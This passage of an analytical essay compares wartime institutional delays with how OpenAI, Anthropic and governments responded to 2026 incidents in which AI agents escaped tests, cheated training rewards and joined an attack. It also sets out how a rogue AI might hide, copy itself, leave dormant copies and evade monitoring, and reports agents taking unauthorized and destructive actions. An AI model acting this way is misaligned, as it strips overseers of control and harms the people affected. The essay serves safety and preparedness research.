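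Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed, and to tell the model which systems it may use. They must also monitor its actions in real time and check that the task can be solved, because agents often look for a way around an impossible task. Within the company, an automated monitor blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

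Unlike OpenAI's August measures, some of Anthropic's most demanding precautions came before any public incident. In February it discarded three days of training after a model learned to earn rewards by cheating. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. These steps are good evidence that an AI company can give up some speed for safety without waiting for a disaster.

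But the first breach happened that same April. Anthropic had focused on its own computers and training tasks, and it concedes that this work overlooked tests, especially those run by outside companies. The US Navy had left a similar gap off its own coast in early 1942. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release had also given no warning of such serious misbehavior, and that it had since added tests for it.

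### Precautions that were already known

Several of the missing precautions were ordinary computer security. OpenAI's report lists isolation, strong authentication and giving each program only the access it needs among the "core security fundamentals". Yet before July, many of OpenAI's research runs shared login credentials for an internal service. OpenAI removed these credentials from new runs within two days of the July outage, so a lack of time or equipment does not explain the earlier delay.

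The evidence for monitoring was weaker. OpenAI claims that its new monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But the company had already expanded the system in response to that breach, so detecting it is an easier test than detecting an unfamiliar attack. Researchers also doubt that better security controls alone can prevent similar incidents as agents improve, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

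OpenAI had nevertheless tried close monitoring and pauses elsewhere in the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company had earlier suspended staff access to a model designed for long tasks, because the model had failed in ways that tests before its internal release had missed. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI had restored limited access under new controls several weeks before this account appeared. The account is dated 20 July, the day OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's leaders had accepted both precautions for staff use of a model but had not applied them to every training run and test that used tools.

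METR may also have warned the companies. According to SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR's report on the risks of frontier AI described agents that cheated and exploited gaps in monitoring. The report seems to predate the attack.

Some of the five stages can be dated for three of these measures:

| Measure | Evidence exists | Leaders accept it | Leaders order it | General use | Competent use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
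| Keeping frontier training off the live internet (OpenAI) | 26 May 2026 at the latest | 20 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 as an emergency step | 1 October 2026 | No clear date |
| Monitoring all training and tests that use tools (OpenAI) | Before July 2026, from staff use | By 18 August 2026 | By 18 August 2026 | Still a goal on 26 August 2026 | No clear date |
| Several layers of protection for outside tests (Anthropic) | By April 2026, from its own systems | After 23 July 2026 | August 2026 | By 31 August 2026 | No clear date |

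The first row is approximate because the emergency step of 20 July covered one research environment and OpenAI later restored some access. By these dates, OpenAI took 55 days to order the measure and another 73 to bring it into general use. The Admiralty took longer both to order convoys and to bring them into general use, but it had to find warships and organize crews, whereas OpenAI could stop a training run within hours.

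The dates in the second row depend on what counts as general use. METR estimated that only 75 to 94 percent of internal agent activity by OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring (CNA, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*). This estimate covers the system up to 21 July, before most of the expansion (The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*). OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

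### Inquiries and promises from governments

Public officials began asking questions within weeks. On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, a group of state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack. They wrote that the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Many of them could already enforce those laws, so they could start an investigation without waiting for legislation on AI. But the letter required no new safeguards, and Casar's questions to Anthropic produced information but no new rules.

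Cooperation between countries moved at about the same pace. In late September President Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed to share information on the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe. The agreement did not set a safety standard for companies. Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", and argued that people wanted to stop the country's progress because it was ahead of China. According to The Straits Times, his administration supports outside evaluation as a way to make AI safer without slowing it down.

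Government testers also made mistakes. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. OpenAI said its GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken two unsanctioned actions in the institute's tests. The institute acknowledged that it had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet, and that this may have contributed.

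### Fast response, slow recognition

These timelines partly support the view that AI companies will act quickly in an emergency. OpenAI began containing its agents on the day it connected them with the attack and stopped the main model five days later. Anthropic started looking for similar problems within two days of a rival's disclosure. Both companies then interrupted valuable training, apparently without being legally required to.

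Critics can reply that the damage had already happened. OpenAI had 14 days between the alarm of 27 June and the start of the attack, and stopping the run would have been far less disruptive than the pauses that followed. Anthropic's first breach went unnoticed for about three months. OpenAI's second failure in September shows that its August measures were incomplete when it restarted training, although that failure seems to have been much less serious.

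The critics are right about prevention, because both companies already knew of precautions that would probably have reduced the harm. But their longest delays came before their leaders recognized what was happening, so the delays don't show that the companies refused to act on a danger they understood. The leaders responded quickly once they recognized it, which suggests they might have acted in June if the warnings had reached them.

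OpenAI's new procedure addresses this weakness. When monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June the staff on call could let the run continue without proving that it was safe. The new procedure will still depend on how carefully the teams judge an alarm. At Anthropic, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training tasks as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer.

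## Would an acute threat from a rogue AI overcome institutional delay?

OpenAI and Anthropic took weeks or months to recognize what their agents were doing in 2026, and then responded within days. An optimist could expect governments and companies to move just as fast against a rogue AI, because the danger would leave them no choice. This expectation depends on four premises:

1. The danger becomes visible while it is still limited.
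2. Leaders agree on its cause.
3. A working defense exists.
4. They can deploy it before the harm is decisive.

Britain in 1917 met all four conditions. Nobody could overlook the sinkings, everyone knew that submarines were responsible, convoys worked, and they came into general use before supplies ran out. But for a rogue AI, the argument fails if any one condition is not met. If each had an 80 percent chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, the chance of meeting all four would be about 41 percent.

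### Who expects a crisis to bring action

In writing on AI policy, a "warning shot" is a public AI failure that stops short of catastrophe. *Warning shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such events change institutions, and gives Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, as an example. Sputnik did provoke a large American response, but nobody doubted who had launched it. The response was also largely an increase in science spending, which did not require anyone powerful to stop what they were doing.

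In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) make a more cautious version of the argument. They think fast AI progress could spur policymakers to act, and that better AI forecasting could help institutions adapt. They also warn that institutions may not speed up along with AI, and that hurried leaders could impose restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable.

*Infinite Potential*, a report from the research organization RAND (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), predicts that American policy on advanced AI will develop mainly through crises, because the technology's effects are too uncertain for the government to set much policy beforehand. It still recommends that the government write contingency plans now, to have more options when a crisis comes.

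Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of halting advanced AI development, disputes that an acute threat would overcome institutional delay in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). In early 2021 he had advised people worried about AI to practice by persuading governments to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. A pandemic had just killed millions of people, and few commercial interests supported the research. He says the campaign achieved "approximately nothing", and he expects AI to be much harder because so much money depends on it. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, also uses the pandemic to argue that people might respond to a clear warning weakly or in a way that backfires.

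Commenters on Soares's post replied that one pandemic is weak evidence, since a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. They cited the slow spread of nuclear weapons and the ban on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. One recalled a researcher's finding that governments can easily ban things nobody really wants, which supports Soares's argument more than theirs. Another pointed out that a warning shot might persuade AI companies to adopt particular safety techniques even if governments did nothing. The pauses of 2026 support this last objection.

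The pandemic is also better evidence about prevention than about emergency defense. Governments that did not ban risky research still closed borders and paid for vaccines within a year. But they responded late. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) quotes the World Health Organization's description of February 2020 as "a lost month". The paper also describes the Morris worm of 1988, a program that spread by accident and halted a tenth of the early internet in under 24 hours. The worm led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team, a useful institution that was created only after the damage.

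### Would a rogue AI cause anything like the shipping losses?

The Admiralty had clear warning of the submarine threat in 1917. Submarines could hide before and after an attack, but shipowners knew when a ship failed to arrive, and the navy could add up the lost tonnage every month. By Jellicoe's count, losses nearly tripled between January and April, yet Britain still had time to recover.

A rogue AI might do its most important work unseen. It could copy itself to rented computers, collect passwords and money, and harm nobody for months. A system capable of planning would have a reason to avoid attention while people could still stop it. The first visible incidents will therefore probably come from weaker systems that hide badly. These incidents could still warn people about stronger systems, but their number would be a poor guide to how many better-hidden systems existed.

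The minelaying submarines of 1915 posed a smaller version of this problem. More losses would have made the Royal Navy more anxious without helping it work out where to look.

For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 experts about how outsiders might detect an AI system operating beyond human control. They identified twelve kinds of trace, including transcripts that users publish, unexpected copies on outside servers, and elaborate methods applied to trivial tasks. Network traffic to a few cloud companies is the most promising place to look, because most of the strongest models run on those companies' computers. But an agent running entirely on its own hardware would not send this traffic, and many of the most revealing records belong to private companies.

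An AI system can also cause harm without escaping. Bollinger and colleagues describe a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine repair in December 2025. It deleted and rebuilt a working system, causing a 13-hour outage. The researchers found that as agents prove useful, people check them less carefully and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Nothing as noticeable as a missing ship would warn people that this was happening, because each decision would look ordinary.

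Even visible harm may fail to prompt action. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lists conditions for an effective warning. Among other things, the event must happen suddenly and early enough, surprise people, and turn them against further AI development. People must also blame AI for it, and a suitable policy must be ready. The post compares two cyberattacks that did not involve AI agents. One cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015 and made little impression outside the security profession. The other hit the Colonial Pipeline's billing systems in 2021 but not the pipeline's controls. The company still stopped pumping, and Americans lined up for gasoline.

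These conditions are stricter than emergency defense requires. The sinkings of early 1917 built up over months, after Germany had announced its campaign, and still forced a decision. The post sets a higher bar because its authors want to stop people developing more general AI, which would need public hostility to the technology. An organization needs much less persuasion to install better monitoring. But the sudden rise in losses was one of Duff's reasons for accepting convoys, so the post is probably right that a steady increase is easier to get used to.

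After the sudden gas attack of April 1915, the British army protected its soldiers within weeks. It could do so because the gas had struck only part of the front and left the army intact. Danger cannot speed up a defense if the first visible attack is decisive. Nobody knows how likely that is with a rogue AI, but one that had stayed hidden could choose more freely when to act than one that had been detected.

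### Would leaders agree on the cause?

Smith and colleagues ran one exercise four times in 2025, each time with different players. Of the about fifty people who took part, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. They played the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis. At the start of the scenario, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were happening around the world, and no one knew who was responsible.

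The players could not choose a response without deciding whom to blame:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favored | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly before it spreads | Urgently needed partner |

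A wrong guess could therefore do lasting damage. If the United States mobilized against China and then discovered a rogue AI, it would have to ask for help from a government it had just threatened. Threat rigidity, if it applies here, would make this mistake more likely, because leaders who fall back on habit would suspect a familiar enemy first.

Rear Admiral Scott had a similar problem off Cape Esperance. He knew that enemy ships were in the area, but not which radar contacts to shoot at.

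After one simulated week, the organizers told the players that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. Real investigators might take longer. After the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI took a week to connect it to its own agents, even though it had the agents' files on its own computers. Investigators outside the company would have had a much harder job.

The players did suggest some measures that would help no matter who was responsible: strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. At Pearl Harbor, closing the watertight doors would have helped the sailors even if no one had yet identified the aircraft on the radar. Such measures are the easiest to order early because leaders who disagree about the cause can still agree on them.

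Confusion about terms adds to the difficulty. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, found no agreed definition of "loss of control" in AI research or other industries. Only some definitions require that nobody can regain control. The researchers propose three levels: deviations, which cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain; and strict loss of control, in which humanity dies out. They worry that vague language will lead people to raise the alarm over minor incidents and miss real early signs. The incidents of 2026 look like deviations, and officials who hear the same term for those and for human extinction may take the next alarm less seriously.

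Governments can agree about a danger and still disagree about the remedy. The GW Regulatory Studies Center discusses the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Both superpowers understood what the bomb could do, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan and had its own bomb by 1949. A rogue AI might unite rivals more easily because it could threaten both at once. But each would still have to reveal something about its own AI systems to prove that it was not responsible.

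### Would a working defense exist?

Ordinary computer security is a proven defense against many current agents while they are still inside a company's systems. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the tools it needs for its task and restricting its permissions after considering every action each tool allows. Gaps in precautions like these contributed to the incidents of 2026.

No defense, including emergency shutdown, has yet been shown to work against a rogue AI that has already spread across many networks. Participants in the RAND exercise doubted whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown. They did not know which robots, vehicles and control systems were in use, who could switch them off, or whether the switches would still work after an attack. Some wanted physical switches built into the machines, many of which come from abroad.

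Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control. An accident might involve many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can supervise them. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for such cases, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. An adversarial system works against the response, so he recommends a planned escalation, in which authorized officials first isolate particular machines and may eventually shut down networks or even power grids.

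The distinction is useful, but it makes decisions slowest against the opponent most able to exploit delay. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that some incidents may unfold faster than people can decide. Governments could reduce this problem by authorizing early, reversible steps in advance for both kinds of incident. A false alarm that isolated a data center for an hour would be expensive but recoverable. Cutting a region's electricity could kill people who depend on medical equipment, so an official should make that decision.

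Gruetzemacher warns that a rogue AI might also survive containment by leaving inactive copies on scattered devices and starting again when the restrictions end. The authorities would have to find and remove those copies before restoring service, perhaps without knowing how many there were. He considers it impossible to regain control in some scenarios, and the only useful work there is to make those scenarios less likely beforehand.

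Leaders may also hesitate because the defense itself could do harm. Duff agreed to try convoys only when heavy losses had made the risk seem acceptable. A leader deciding whether to shut down a power grid would want similarly strong evidence that inaction was worse, and might get it too late. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing food, medicine and power supplies for a shutdown. If leaders know the country can cope, they will probably order a shutdown sooner.

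### Could it arrive in time?

Defenders against a rogue AI would have some advantages over the Admiralty. After deciding to adopt convoys, Britain took about 22 weeks to bring them into general use, while a software company can send a correction to millions of computers in a day. AI can also help find and fix weaknesses. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, report that Google used it to find a flaw in SQLite, a common database program, and repaired the flaw before release. Defenders would also benefit from concentrated control, as Dowding did in 1940. A few firms control the strongest models and the data centers that run them, so a handful of executives could cut off a large share of the computing power available to a rogue system.

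But not everyone installs a correction after it is sent out. Murphy and Stone cite British government figures showing that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Many firms spend little on security because they do not expect an attack, and tend to spend much more only after suffering one themselves. Hospitals, water companies and small manufacturers could not all learn that way during a fast attack.

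Disputes over authority could also delay a response. The forum post *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* raises the question of who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency. A company can stop its own model within hours but cannot order a foreign data center to disconnect. A government that can give such an order may depend on the company to explain what is happening. The company whose model has escaped would know the most about it, but would also have the most to lose from admitting the escape early.

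Defenders may depend on the systems they suspect. If a company uses one AI model to write its software, monitor its other agents and investigate incidents, it may have no independent way to check that model. Switching it off might also stop essential work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues more generally that the authority to shut a system down has little value if an organization has no acceptable way to keep its services running afterward. People also need enough information to recognize a problem and enough time to act.

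A rogue AI would probably adapt faster than past enemies did. German submarines took weeks to move from the American east coast to less protected waters, and King's staff could follow the change in the monthly losses. A software agent might change its methods within minutes of meeting a new defense. Automated defenses could also respond quickly, unlike a committee that meets once a week.

Recent progress in AI gives a rough idea of how much AI capability might grow during a delay. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) puts the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates roughly four months. If the relevant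 capability doubled every four months, it would grow by a factor of about 4.8 (2 to the power of 9/4) during a nine-month delay, as long as the one from February to November 1917. The table applies the same calculation to other delays and to a slower rate.

| Delay | Length | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas protection, April–June 1915 | 1.5 months | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
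| American coastal convoys, January–July 1942 | about 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| British ocean convoys, February–November 1917 | 9 months | 4.8 times | 2.2 times |
| Mine-resistant trucks, from the first large request to the bulk order, 2005–2007 | 26 months | about 90 times | 9.5 times |

At the faster rate, a defense designed in February might face a much more capable opponent by the time people had learned to use it well. Submarines also improved during the First World War, but by far less than fivefold in nine months.

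Task length is a weak measure of threat, however. Doubling the length of the programming jobs a model can finish does not double the harm it can do. The measure leaves out how many copies are running, what passwords and money they have, whether they can avoid detection, and whether they pursue unauthorized goals. The tests mostly use well-defined computer tasks with clear scores, while a rogue AI would face people trying to stop it. An escaped system's abilities might also stop growing unless it could improve itself or obtain a newer model. The trend may not continue for 26 months, so the last row is best read as a warning against extrapolating that far.

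Defenders can use better AI as well, so the difference between the attacker's and defenders' rates of improvement matters more than the attacker's rate alone. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people and institutions can control. They stress that the two have no common scale, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose defenders begin with twice the strength of a rogue AI, whose strength doubles every four months. If the defenders double their strength every twelve months, they still lose their lead after six months. If they double it every six months, the lead lasts a year, and if they double it every four months, they never lose it.

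Acute danger would probably make leaders decide faster, as it did in 1917, and some software defenses could then spread much faster than convoys did. This argument for optimism is fairly convincing for a clumsy rogue AI that causes obvious but limited harm. It is much weaker for one that hides well, because leaders would not feel the danger until their best chance to stop it had passed.

### What the preparedness studies find missing

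Researchers had begun to study this problem before the incidents of 2026. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how well the American government could detect and respond to urgent threats from AI, including loss of control. It borrowed methods from counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts also prepare for threats whose form and timing they cannot predict. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended making policymakers more aware of the risks and able to respond quickly under uncertainty.

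*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) recommended protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model, so preventing theft or self-copying is much easier than finding every copy later. Stix and colleagues called for emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

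Governments have begun preparing for AI emergencies. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers facing an AI crisis. But listing AI incidents as emergencies does not show that anyone knows how to respond to them. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that early warnings now look likelier than AI safety researchers once assumed, and that almost nobody is working out how to use one, especially if the evidence is ambiguous.

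Most of the gaps these studies identify resemble causes of delay in wartime:

| Missing preparation | Source | Delay it would reduce | Wartime parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring independent of AI companies | Bollinger and colleagues | Leaders do not know about the threat | Minelaying submarines, 1915 |
| Clear levels of severity | Stix and colleagues | Staff dismiss an alarm or cannot rank it | The radar contact at Oahu, 1941 |
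| A named person or body in charge | *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* | Each office waits for another | The request for mine-resistant trucks, 2005 |
| A detailed response plan | Smith and colleagues | Equipment arrives without procedures | The Oahu warning center, 1941 |
| Ways to shut down particular systems | Smith and colleagues | Leaders decide but lack the means | Escorts in 1917 |
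| Supplies and services that can survive a shutdown | Gruetzemacher | Leaders fear the cost of acting | Fears of losing whole convoys, 1917 |

Naming who has the authority to act may be the easiest measure to put in place. It might have kept the Marines' first large request for mine-resistant trucks from stalling between offices. A government would need to state who may order a data center to disconnect, on what evidence and for how long, and who takes over if that person is unavailable. It could do this before anyone agreed on how likely a rogue AI was.

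Plans also need practice. The RAND exercises lasted two hours and required no preparation, which let many people take part and helped the organizers discover what was missing. But players only discussed shutting systems down, whereas Tizard's exercises at Biggin Hill used real aircraft. In a comparable exercise, a cloud company would isolate a group of machines, restore the services that depended on them, and record how long each step took. The results would be much better evidence than an official's opinion that a shutdown was feasible.

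Rehearsal would also help with training and new procedures, the stage that danger speeds up least. Steckler expects military units to need both even in a total war. Staff at a power company would similarly need practice running it without their usual software, which an emergency order could not give them overnight.

Preparation helps less when the same resources are wanted for something else. Joubert had suitable Liberators in 1942 but preferred to use them elsewhere. AI companies need computing power and skilled engineers for monitoring, but they also want them for training new models. A company may also fear that competitors will overtake it if it stops alone. If an emergency plan named a commander but didn't settle these priorities, people would still be arguing about them in the first days of the crisis. Companies and governments could settle some of them earlier by agreeing which evidence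 would oblige a company to stop training, how much computing power it must then give to the response, and whether its competitors must stop too.
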